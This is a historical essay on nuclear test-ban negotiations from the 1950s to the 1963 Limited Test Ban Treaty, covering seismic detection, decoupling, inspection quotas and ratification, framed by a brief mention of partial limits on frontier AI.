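# From the Limited Test Ban to the Comprehensive Test Ban: nuclear testing limits step by step, and what they suggest for limits on frontier AI

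## Nuclear tests, their detection, and the question of partial bans

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to learn how it performs or what it does to its surroundings. The United States carried out the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and governments have carried out more than 2,000 since. Public opposition to testing grew into a political force from the mid-1950s, and between 1963 and 1996 governments agreed to limits in stages. A 1963 treaty banned its members from testing anywhere but underground, and two US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s capped the size of underground explosions. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but thirty years after its adoption it has still not entered into force, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. The Russian daily Kommersant counts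 179 countries that have ratified it, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, are not among them, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

A partial ban covers only some kinds or sizes of nuclear test. Historians and negotiators disagree about whether the partial bans brought the full ban closer or delayed it. Several proposals to limit frontier AI (the most capable AI models) raise the same question, because they would also start with a partial limit and tighten it later.

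### What a test teaches

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb, called the primary, to heat and squeeze a second stage until light atoms fuse. Much of the work of testing goes into the primary. According to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide for diplomats published by the UN's disarmament research institute, it takes several tests to get a primary that reliably ignites fusion, and many more to make it smaller and lighter. The primary is by far the heaviest part of the weapon, so its weight helps determine which missile can carry the weapon and how far.

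Safety is another reason to test. Every nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a crash or a fire can set off. Designers therefore want a weapon that will almost certainly not produce a nuclear explosion if something strikes it at a single point, and they prefer explosives that tolerate rough handling. These explosives burn differently from older ones, so the weapon's design has to change, and the US government held that the new design needed a nuclear test. Some American and Soviet scientists disagreed. They argued that most safety improvements concern the mechanical and electrical parts of the trigger system, which engineers can test without a nuclear explosion.

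Effects tests are instead meant to show what an explosion does to other equipment. In one such test, Huron King, American engineers ran an open pipe from the bottom of a shaft up to a vacuum chamber with a satellite inside. They let the first burst of radiation through, then shut the pipe. Such tests were a small share of the total. In the late 1980s the United States conducted more than a dozen tests a year in Nevada, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study by the US Congress's technical advisers. Over 90 percent were in vertical drill holes, and most of those were for developing new weapons.

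Tests to check that old weapons still worked were rarer than the public argument would suggest. Schmalberger reports that they made up only 0.4 percent of American nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1986, and he thinks this weakens the case for continued testing. Defenders of testing said that nuclear tests had revealed 75 percent of all reliability problems in the US stockpile. The two figures can both be right, since a test fired for one reason may expose a fault that nobody was looking for. But they support different policies, and the reliability argument persisted.

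A limit on testing mainly slows the arrival of new designs, and it slows the most novel ones most. Schmalberger cites an estimate that the X-ray laser and related devices, which the United States studied in the 1980s for missile defence, would have needed at least 200 test explosions just to prove feasible. A new missile, by contrast, could often carry a warhead that had already been tested. Test limits take no existing weapons out of service. At most, they lower the owner's confidence in those weapons over the decades, and supporters and opponents of a full ban disagreed even about that in the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, an American survey from the mid-1980s. Opponents expected small changes in materials and manufacture to add up until nobody could vouch for a rebuilt warhead. Supporters answered that technicians could inspect the parts, detonate the weapon without its nuclear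 core, and rebuild it to the original specification.

### Yield, fallout and the four environments

The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, measured in tons, kilotons or megatons of the explosive TNT. A kiloton was originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, but because the energy TNT releases varies, physicists fixed it at 10¹² calories. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a cap of 150 kilotons, between eleven and twelve times the Hiroshima yield. The largest American test, Bravo, in the Pacific in 1954, reached 15,000 kilotons.

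Governments have tested in four environments: the atmosphere, outer space, under water and underground. The difference that mattered to the public was fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion throws into the air and that comes down later, often far away. The Bravo test showed the danger. Its designers expected about 6,000 kilotons and got two and a half times as much, and the forecast of where the debris would drift was also wrong. *Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* recounts that fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, giving 23 of its crew radiation sickness, and reached the inhabitants of two of the Marshall Islands a hundred miles to the east.

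The rock around a deep underground test normally holds the debris in. This outline of the process follows the study's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Within a fraction of a second, the explosion vaporizes the rock around it and opens a cavity full of hot steam and gas. The shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outward, and the rock then springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch. This "containment cage" squeezes the rock harder than the gas can push, so cracks close and new ones do not form. As the gas cools, the cavity's roof usually falls in, and the cold rubble condenses the steam. The remaining gas seeps into pores in the rock. Crews also plug the shaft before the test to keep gas from escaping through it.

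Depth matters as well. In Nevada the engineers' rule for the late 1980s was

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3),

with a minimum of 600 feet. For 150 kilotons that gives about 2,100 feet, or 650 metres. The cube root means that eight times the yield needs only twice the depth, so large tests could go underground without absurdly deep holes. An earlier rule had 300 in place of 400. When a 1958 test called Blanca followed it exactly, radioactive material broke through to the surface, and the testers added a margin.

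Containment sometimes failed in later tests too. In 1970 a test called Baneberry vented a cloud that monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border, probably in part because weak, waterlogged clay could not hold the containment cage. Still, underground tests released far less radioactivity than open-air tests. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, atmospheric tests in Nevada released about 12 billion curies (a unit of radioactivity), while American underground tests from 1971 to 1988 released about 54,000. That is roughly half a percent of what a single 1-kiloton explosion above ground would have released. A government could therefore answer most of the complaint about fallout by moving its tests underground, and still go on designing weapons.

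### Three tasks that the word "detection" runs together

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water are fairly easy to detect. By the late 1940s, monitoring services could pick up even small atmospheric explosions from their sound and from radioactive debris in the air. Satellites could later detect the flash of light and, for tests in space, the X-rays. The listening equipment that navies use to find submarines also picks up underwater tests. Underground tests are harder to monitor. They send seismic waves through the earth, as earthquakes do. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a late-1980s paper by Columbia University seismologists, divides the monitoring into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion, and estimating its yield.

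Detecting an event means noticing that something shook the ground and locating it. Seismometers are sensitive enough, but background noise from wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic limits what they can detect. In July 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about thirty times stronger than the noise, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

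Identification means distinguishing a nuclear test from other seismic events. Depth and location alone ruled out more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union, which were either too deep to drill to or in places where no one could plausibly have tested. For the rest, seismologists look at the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes outward in all directions at once, so every station records a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Earthquakes also put a larger share of their energy into waves that travel along the surface. Still, the National Academies estimated that about a hundred Soviet earthquakes a year produced signals at least as large as that of a test of just under a kiloton in hard rock, and each needed this closer analysis.

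Quarry and mining blasts are harder to distinguish from nuclear tests, because they are explosions too. A government might also cheat, for instance by decoupling, which means firing the device in a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal. This is still a concern. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect muffled tests of the kind that China allegedly conducts in secret, though China denies testing.

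Seismic data alone can locate an event only to within 10 to 25 kilometres. This is why, from the first negotiations onward, there were demands for on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors could look for escaped radioactive gas or disturbed ground.

To estimate a test's yield, seismologists measure ground motion, express it on a logarithmic scale as magnitude, and convert magnitude into yield by comparison with explosions of known size. The conversion depends on the ground, because a shot in deep, dry, loose sediment may pass on only a tenth as much energy as the same shot in hard rock. Without trial explosions of known yield at the other side's test site, an analyst can overestimate the yield of every test there, or underestimate every one.

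The treaty determines which of these tasks matters. Under a full ban, any nuclear explosion is a violation, whatever its size, so the dispute is over detecting and identifying small ones. Under a 150-kiloton cap, nobody doubts that a test took place, and the dispute is over whether it was 140 kilotons or 170. For the caps of the 1970s, the Columbia paper calls the first two steps easy and the third "remarkably contentious". A partial ban may therefore create a verification problem that a full ban would not.

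Better instruments alone cannot settle whether a test ban is verifiable. The Office of Technology Assessment treats "verifiable" as partly a political judgment. Tests below some yield will always be too small to monitor with confidence, and someone has to decide whether what a country could gain by cheating with tests that small outweighs the benefits of the treaty.

### How a partial ban might help or hinder a full one

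A partial ban could make the next step easier in at least five ways. It can build trust between rivals, as the 1963 treaty did when it brought relief after the Cuban missile crisis. It can give the parties practice in checking one another, and the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions set a precedent by letting foreign observers attend certain large blasts. It may lead to standing bodies, such as the joint US-Soviet consultative committees that accompanied the yield limits. It may also attract supporters, as the 1963 treaty did, which 111 countries had signed by September 1984. Finally, it can put a promise into law. The preamble of the 1963 treaty named the end of all test explosions as a goal, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated its words.

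A partial ban could also make the next step harder in four ways. First, it can calm the public. The National Academies judged that the end of American and Soviet atmospheric tests reduced the pressure for a full ban. Second, it encourages substitution, a shift from what a limit forbids to what it still allows. After 1963, testing of new weapons continued underground. Third, opponents demand concessions in return for their consent. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the 1963 treaty only after President Kennedy's administration promised, among other things, a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests. Fourth, it can use up political effort that a full ban needs, as when senators in the early 1980s pressed President Reagan to ratify the two yield treaties already on the Senate's calendar.

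These effects can all be real at once, and the list does not show which were large. How to judge the partial treaty depends largely on whether a full ban was ever achievable. If it was, the partial treaty may have displaced it. But if the weapons laboratories and the military would have blocked a full ban anyway, the partial treaty displaced little, and a decade of little progress afterwards is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

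| Treaty | Signed | What it forbids | What it leaves allowed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) | 5 August 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground explosions that spread debris beyond the testing state's borders | Contained underground tests of any size | 10 October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), US-Soviet | 3 July 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Underground weapon tests up to 150 kilotons, at declared sites | 1990 |
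| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET), US-Soviet | 28 May 1976 | Single civil explosions above 150 kilotons; group explosions above 1,500 kilotons in total | Smaller civil explosions, and groups in which no single explosion exceeds 150 kilotons | 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Open for signature from 24 September 1996 | Every nuclear explosion, military or civil | Computer simulation, and experiments without a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction | Not in force |

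## 1954 to 1963: talks on a full ban end in a partial one

The three governments that signed the 1963 treaty had spent most of the previous five years trying to ban every nuclear test. They settled for a partial ban because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests.

Public pressure to stop testing began with the fallout from the Bravo test in 1954. One of the contaminated fishermen died, and later that year debris from a Soviet test came down over Japan. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if testing continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted new weapons, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. Its own studies, however, raised questions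 about radioactive strontium in food, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents. President Eisenhower worried about how the tests looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But the Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and he did not overrule them for four years.

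In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada and the first underground test to keep all its debris in the rock. The weapons laboratory at Livermore had good reason to test underground, since it had sometimes waited three weeks for a wind that would carry fallout in the right direction. But the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe explained in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that a method devised to get rid of fallout might also be the best way to hide a test.

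About two weeks after Rainier, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in November Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee whose members were much more favorable to a test ban than the Commission. In April 1958 a panel under Bethe told Eisenhower that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground tests down to one or two kilotons. The panel added that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead.

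By then the Soviets had finished a large test series and announced that they would stop testing if the West did too. Eisenhower called this a gimmick, but he proposed that scientists from both sides meet to study how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed to the meeting. The Soviets took a treaty for granted and expected the scientists to prepare it, while the Americans expected them to find out whether one was feasible.

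### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva for seven weeks from 1 July 1958. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the sea. For underground tests, they had records of only one nuclear explosion, Rainier. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the first movement at every station was a push. That method needs several clear recordings from different directions, so smaller tests require more stations.

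Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought existing earthquake stations could handle the underground part. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more would take some 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismic instruments, and ten ships. This network was expected to identify 90 percent of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small share of those around one kiloton.

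The experts' report, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year would still look like a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the suspicious ones. The experts left it to the diplomats to agree on who would order inspections. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

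Eisenhower considered the report a good enough basis for negotiations. On 22 August he proposed that talks on a full ban begin on 31 October, and offered to stop testing for a year from the day they began. All three nuclear powers rushed to carry out tests in the weeks before then.

### New data from Nevada

Hardtack II, the American test series in that rush, included several underground shots. In January 1959 the American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, based on seismologists' analysis of those shots, the Geneva network would identify tests reliably only from about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

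The argument turned on how to convert ground motion into yield. Barth follows it in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, a 1998 study of the technical talks held in Geneva late in 1959. For the Blanca shot, the largest of the underground tests, the Soviet scientists got an average magnitude of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8. The Soviets had thrown out readings from a belt of distances where the structure of the earth's mantle weakens the waves, and from two Californian stations with oddly low values. The Americans kept every reading. From the whole series they derived

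American: magnitude = 3.65 + log(yield)

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log(yield)

with yield in kilotons and logarithms to base ten. A one-kiloton test then has magnitude 3.65 by one formula and 4.2 by the other. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so that half a unit mattered a great deal. The Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets 3,000.

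Every scientist at the talks took his own government's side, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. Barth found no sign that Washington had instructed its scientists to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were poor enough to support both sides' interpretations.

Richards and Zavales report that Romney's 100 to 500 ambiguous earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China turned out to be approximately zero, but this became clear only in the early 1970s. Neither side's formula was quite right either. One that seismologists published for Nevada in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' values. In 1959, however, Romney was a respected seismologist telling a cautious president that a full ban would produce hundreds of false alarms a year on communist territory.

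### The big hole

Decoupling weakened the experts' finding even more. In an ordinary underground test, the explosion pushes the surrounding rock permanently outward, sending out a strong seismic wave. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that if the bomb went off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would stay within their elastic limit, so they would give a little and spring back. Most of the energy would heat the gas in the cavity, and the distant signal would be up to 300 times weaker.

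A government panel under Lloyd Berkner, whose members included both Latter and Bethe, calculated in March 1959 how big the hole must be. The pressure in the cavity rises with the yield and falls with the volume. According to Berkner's *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, one kiloton needs 150,000 cubic metres if the rock can stand 50 atmospheres, which gives

volume in cubic metres = 150,000 × yield in kilotons × 50 / (permitted pressure in atmospheres).

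A 20-kiloton test, somewhat larger than the Hiroshima bomb, would need a cavity of three million cubic metres to keep the pressure to 50 atmospheres. That is a sphere about 180 metres across. The panel assumed that the walls could safely bear a pressure equal to that of the overlying rock, roughly one atmosphere for every five metres of depth, so the cavity should be at least 250 metres down. If the cavity made the signal 300 times weaker, the test would look like one of 67 tons, well below the 5,000 tons that the Geneva network was supposed to detect. The panel thought that engineers could wash such a cavity out of a salt dome for about a million dollars per kiloton, or 20 million dollars in total.

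The panel's theory gave an even larger reduction, by a factor of 700, but in its official conclusion the panel vouched only for "a factor of ten or more". It did not know whether real rock would crack. The Cowboy tests, which set off up to 2,000 pounds of ordinary explosive in cavities in a salt dome, were the first serious check.

The tests confirmed that setting off a charge in a large cavity weakens its signal. Latter (1960) reported in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that a charge in a large enough cavity gave a signal about 120 times weaker than the same charge packed tightly in the same salt. He kept his figure of 300 for comparisons with Nevada, because he believed that salt muffled even a tightly packed shot. Unexpectedly, a cavity that was much too small still muffled the signal, though less effectively. Latter concluded that a tester could hide a 20-kiloton explosion in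 a cavity built for one or two kilotons, and cavities of that size already existed.

A test in December 1961 contradicted part of Latter's estimate. His increase from 120 to 300 required explosions in salt to produce weaker signals than explosions in Nevada rock. But Gnome, a three-kiloton nuclear shot in New Mexican salt, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada rock. Even with a reduction factor of 120, his 20-kiloton explosion would look like one of 170 tons, so the threat to the network remained. The practical obstacles were more serious. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a shot of just 100 tons and allowed a year and 3.2 million dollars. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, even though they did not have to keep the work secret. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that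 data on decoupled nuclear explosions were still very sparse half a century later. The United States raised the idea of decoupling again in its allegation about a 2020 event at Lop Nur in China.

Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Latter, who did not, presented the theory to the Soviets together. Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". The theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale, and the Russians asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one.

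### Partial offers, and a pause that ended badly

As the problem of policing underground tests grew, Eisenhower offered on 13 April 1959 to ban only the tests that everyone agreed they could police, those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused, saying that the United States would go on testing underground and in space, and that all tests could be policed anyway.

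The next American offer, of 11 February 1960, added a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and joint research to lower the threshold. Because seismic stations record magnitude directly, negotiators did not have to argue about rock types and cavities. American officials took 4.75 to mean 19 or 20 kilotons, but later work put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The limit would therefore have held Soviet tests to a quarter of the yield allowed for American tests.

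The Soviets, unaware of this, accepted the threshold in March, but they also wanted a moratorium on all smaller tests and no fixed quota of inspections. Eisenhower consulted Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and agreed to a moratorium on the condition that the two sides first sign a threshold treaty with a quota. They still had to settle the size of the quota and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

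By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had already discussed a ban on testing in certain environments, which they signed in 1963, and a cap on underground tests, which returned in 1974. The talks also covered peaceful explosions, the subject of the 1976 treaty, and in March 1961 the Americans offered to let Soviet inspectors look inside the devices. The 1960 package was stricter than any of the later partial treaties because, with its moratorium, it would have stopped all testing, at least for a time.

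Meanwhile, the informal testing pause that began in 1958 held for almost three years. Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. Within 60 days it fired 30 atmospheric shots, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 57 or 58 megatons. It had obviously been preparing for a long time. The US government had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case it looked as if the United States planned to break the pause.

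The episode hardened American opinion against any pause without inspection. That September the Americans and British offered a ban on atmospheric tests, which Moscow turned down. In November Moscow proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea, with a moratorium on underground tests while talks on controls continued. The Americans and British turned it down because it specified no control system.

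James Goodby, an American official on the test-ban talks, had concluded by early 1962 that a full ban was unlikely. In interviews published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, he describes drafting two treaties that summer, one banning all tests and one banning them only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The West offered the Soviets a choice between them on 27 August 1962. The Soviets rejected the full ban because it required inspections and the limited one because it allowed underground tests.

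### Three inspections or seven

By then, the dispute had narrowed, at least in public, to a single number. Richards and Zavales and the National Academies both describe how that number changed.

| Date | Annual inspections in the Soviet Union that the West asked for | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No fixed number |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | None |
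| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Not pressed | None |

In a letter of 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev returned to the Soviet offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. He believed that this would close the deal, because he understood that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that Washington might accept between two and four. Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy wrote that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding" and that he had hoped the Soviets would match the American reduction. He treated Khrushchev's offer as a starting point for further bargaining. Khrushchev later told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his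 colleagues to get their agreement to three inspections.

By the standard its planners used in 1960, the United States could have accepted a number of inspections near the Soviet figure. The planners had thought that inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events would deter cheating. By August 1962, better earthquake records had cut the expected number of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year, so inspecting 30 percent would have meant three to five inspections. This comparison slightly favors the Soviet position, because the full ban now covered smaller tests too, and smaller earthquakes are more common.

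The dispute over the number of inspections was also about what inspectors could do. Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev in April 1963 that he wanted to fix the quota first and leave the details for later, but they could not settle on a quota until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do. They called this an impasse (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Goodby remembers asking the Soviets to describe an inspection so that the Americans could judge how many they needed, but the Soviets would not discuss it.

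Khrushchev feared that inspections would be used for espionage. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson's last talks in Moscow records his prediction, in July 1962, that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most and probably none. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to find his missiles. Khrushchev confirmed this concern in his memoirs, writing that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

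The Americans feared secret tests. A Pentagon-led panel estimated in 1962 that even the proposed system would miss tests below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in Nevada-type rock and below 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment, and that tests this small would be enough to study most of the important principles of weapon design. Kennedy also needed two thirds of the votes in the Senate to approve a treaty. Goodby doubted that the Senate would accept three inspections, though he thought it might accept five.

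### Moscow, July 1963

The missile crisis had left both leaders wanting some kind of agreement. The April letter included an offer to send senior envoys to Moscow, which Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He also called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called the speech the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt, according to Bechhoefer's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (1973).

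Washington's official goal was still a full ban, but in private it was less committed. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from the papers of General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a planning meeting on 13 June. The Defense Department preferred to push an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and one of its officials liked the idea as a way to move the government away from the full ban. Thompson, by now back in Washington, raised the partial ban. He also thought the United States could tacitly hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets did too many of their own, and he may or may not have told them so. If he did, according to the memorandum, they must have regarded the American underground programme that followed as unfair.

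On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests.

Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow with instructions to seek a full ban and to accept a partial one if he had to. At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev told him that the Soviet Union would not accept a single inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Khrushchev also saw no point in a meeting of seismologists, which Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham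 proposed, and he handed over a draft treaty banning tests in three environments that same afternoon.

Harriman accepted the partial ban as a first step that would not prejudice a later ban underground. The two sides quickly settled the remaining issues. The Americans gave up a clause on peaceful explosions and got one allowing withdrawal, and Khrushchev did not insist on the non-aggression pact he wanted. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July. It closely followed the limited draft that the Soviet Union had rejected eleven months earlier. Khrushchev had told Harriman on the first day of the talks that a partial ban would calm the public about fallout but would not stop the arms race.

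### How close a full ban came

The case that a full ban was within reach rests mostly on the winter and spring of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were four inspections a year apart. Burr and Montford show that Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five if the Soviets agreed on how inspections would work. Some participants thought five was the natural compromise. The technical objection to a full ban was also weaker than it looked. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network that the experts had designed.

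But nearly every remaining step toward a full ban would have been difficult. The two sides had not agreed on what inspectors could do or on the number of automatic seismic stations. Khrushchev had offered three inspections as a political favour and never offered more. The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that American superiority required testing in all environments, and their opposition in Senate hearings would probably have defeated a treaty. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called a full ban in 1963 "impossible" because of the dispute over verification. That explanation is too narrow because it leaves out the opposition within the United States.

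By the time Harriman reached Moscow, the full ban was almost certainly out of reach. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, cite Carl Kaysen, a member of the delegation, who said that the Americans telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, whom they would have needed for any discussion of underground tests, and nobody answered. A deal at five inspections a few months earlier seems possible but unlikely, and the Senate might well have rejected it. The partial draft, available since August 1962, may have made both governments readier to give up on a full ban, but this is harder to judge. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted the partial ban in the same speech, but the documents do not show that he would have kept the offer open without a partial ban to sign.

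## 1963 to 1973: the Limited Test Ban and the move underground

The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. In the ten years after 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union held all their nuclear tests underground and conducted more tests than in the ten years before.

### Five articles and no inspectors

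The treaty has five articles, which Bechhoefer reprints in full. Each member promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". The Western draft of August 1962 had a separate article on peaceful explosions. When the Soviets would not accept it, the Americans added the phrase so that nobody could justify an explosion in the open air as engineering. Some critics, including former President Eisenhower, worried that these words would also stop the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war. The State Department's legal adviser told the Senate that they would not.

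A separate rule covers underground tests. The treaty forbids an explosion "in any other environment" if radioactive debris from it turns up outside the testing state's borders. The drafters avoided a plain exemption for underground tests because a government could then have buried a bomb under three feet of dirt and still complied with the treaty. Their rule favors large countries, since debris from a leak in central Siberia may settle before it reaches a border, while debris from the same leak in Panama would cross one. The rule also sets no minimum amount of debris, so a literal reading makes any trace that another country can detect and attribute a violation.

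Members must also not encourage or take part in anyone else's forbidden tests. The United States therefore refused export licences for parts that France wanted for its test programme, although the French apparently got the important ones from Sweden. The Pentagon, however, ran a secret programme called Nice Dog to monitor French tests in the Pacific and learn from them about weapon effects. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents, State Department officials objected in 1972 that this amounted to taking part. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, let the programme continue.

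In the preamble, the three governments declared that they sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and would keep negotiating for it. They referred to this aim again in Article I and added that the debris rule would not prejudice a later ban on underground tests, but they set no date for such a ban.

The amendment article gave the other members some leverage. A third of the members can force a conference on a proposed amendment, but adopting it requires a majority that includes the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The other members can therefore make these three discuss a full ban, but any of the three can block it, as the United States did in 1991.

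A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, saw no need for this clause because he thought any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on it, and Harriman told Gromyko there would be no treaty without it. The Americans expected to feel bound by a treaty with no exit clause, but they did not expect the same of the Soviets, who had ended the last testing pause with a public announcement and a test. Several later treaties have similar clauses, and as of 1973 no state had used one.

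The treaty provides for no inspections, no exchange of data and no organization, so each member relies on its own instruments. Leaving these out allowed the negotiators to finish the text in ten days, but it also left nobody responsible for deciding whether a leak was a violation.

### What ratification cost

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 for testing in all environments, but in August they agreed to support the treaty, for reasons given in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They believed the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. They thought the Soviets could eventually catch up in small weapons by testing underground, though at great expense. They did not worry much about cheating. They thought the political gains, such as a deeper split between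 Moscow and Beijing and a slower spread of nuclear weapons, outweighed the technical losses. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria" would make the West less willing to spend on defence.

They asked for four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
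- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, took these concerns to Kennedy. On 10 September he gave them his "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in writing. The letter won over Dirksen and, with him, the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Kennedy might have won approval with smaller promises, but he could hardly have known that beforehand, and the count would have been very different if the Chiefs had opposed him.

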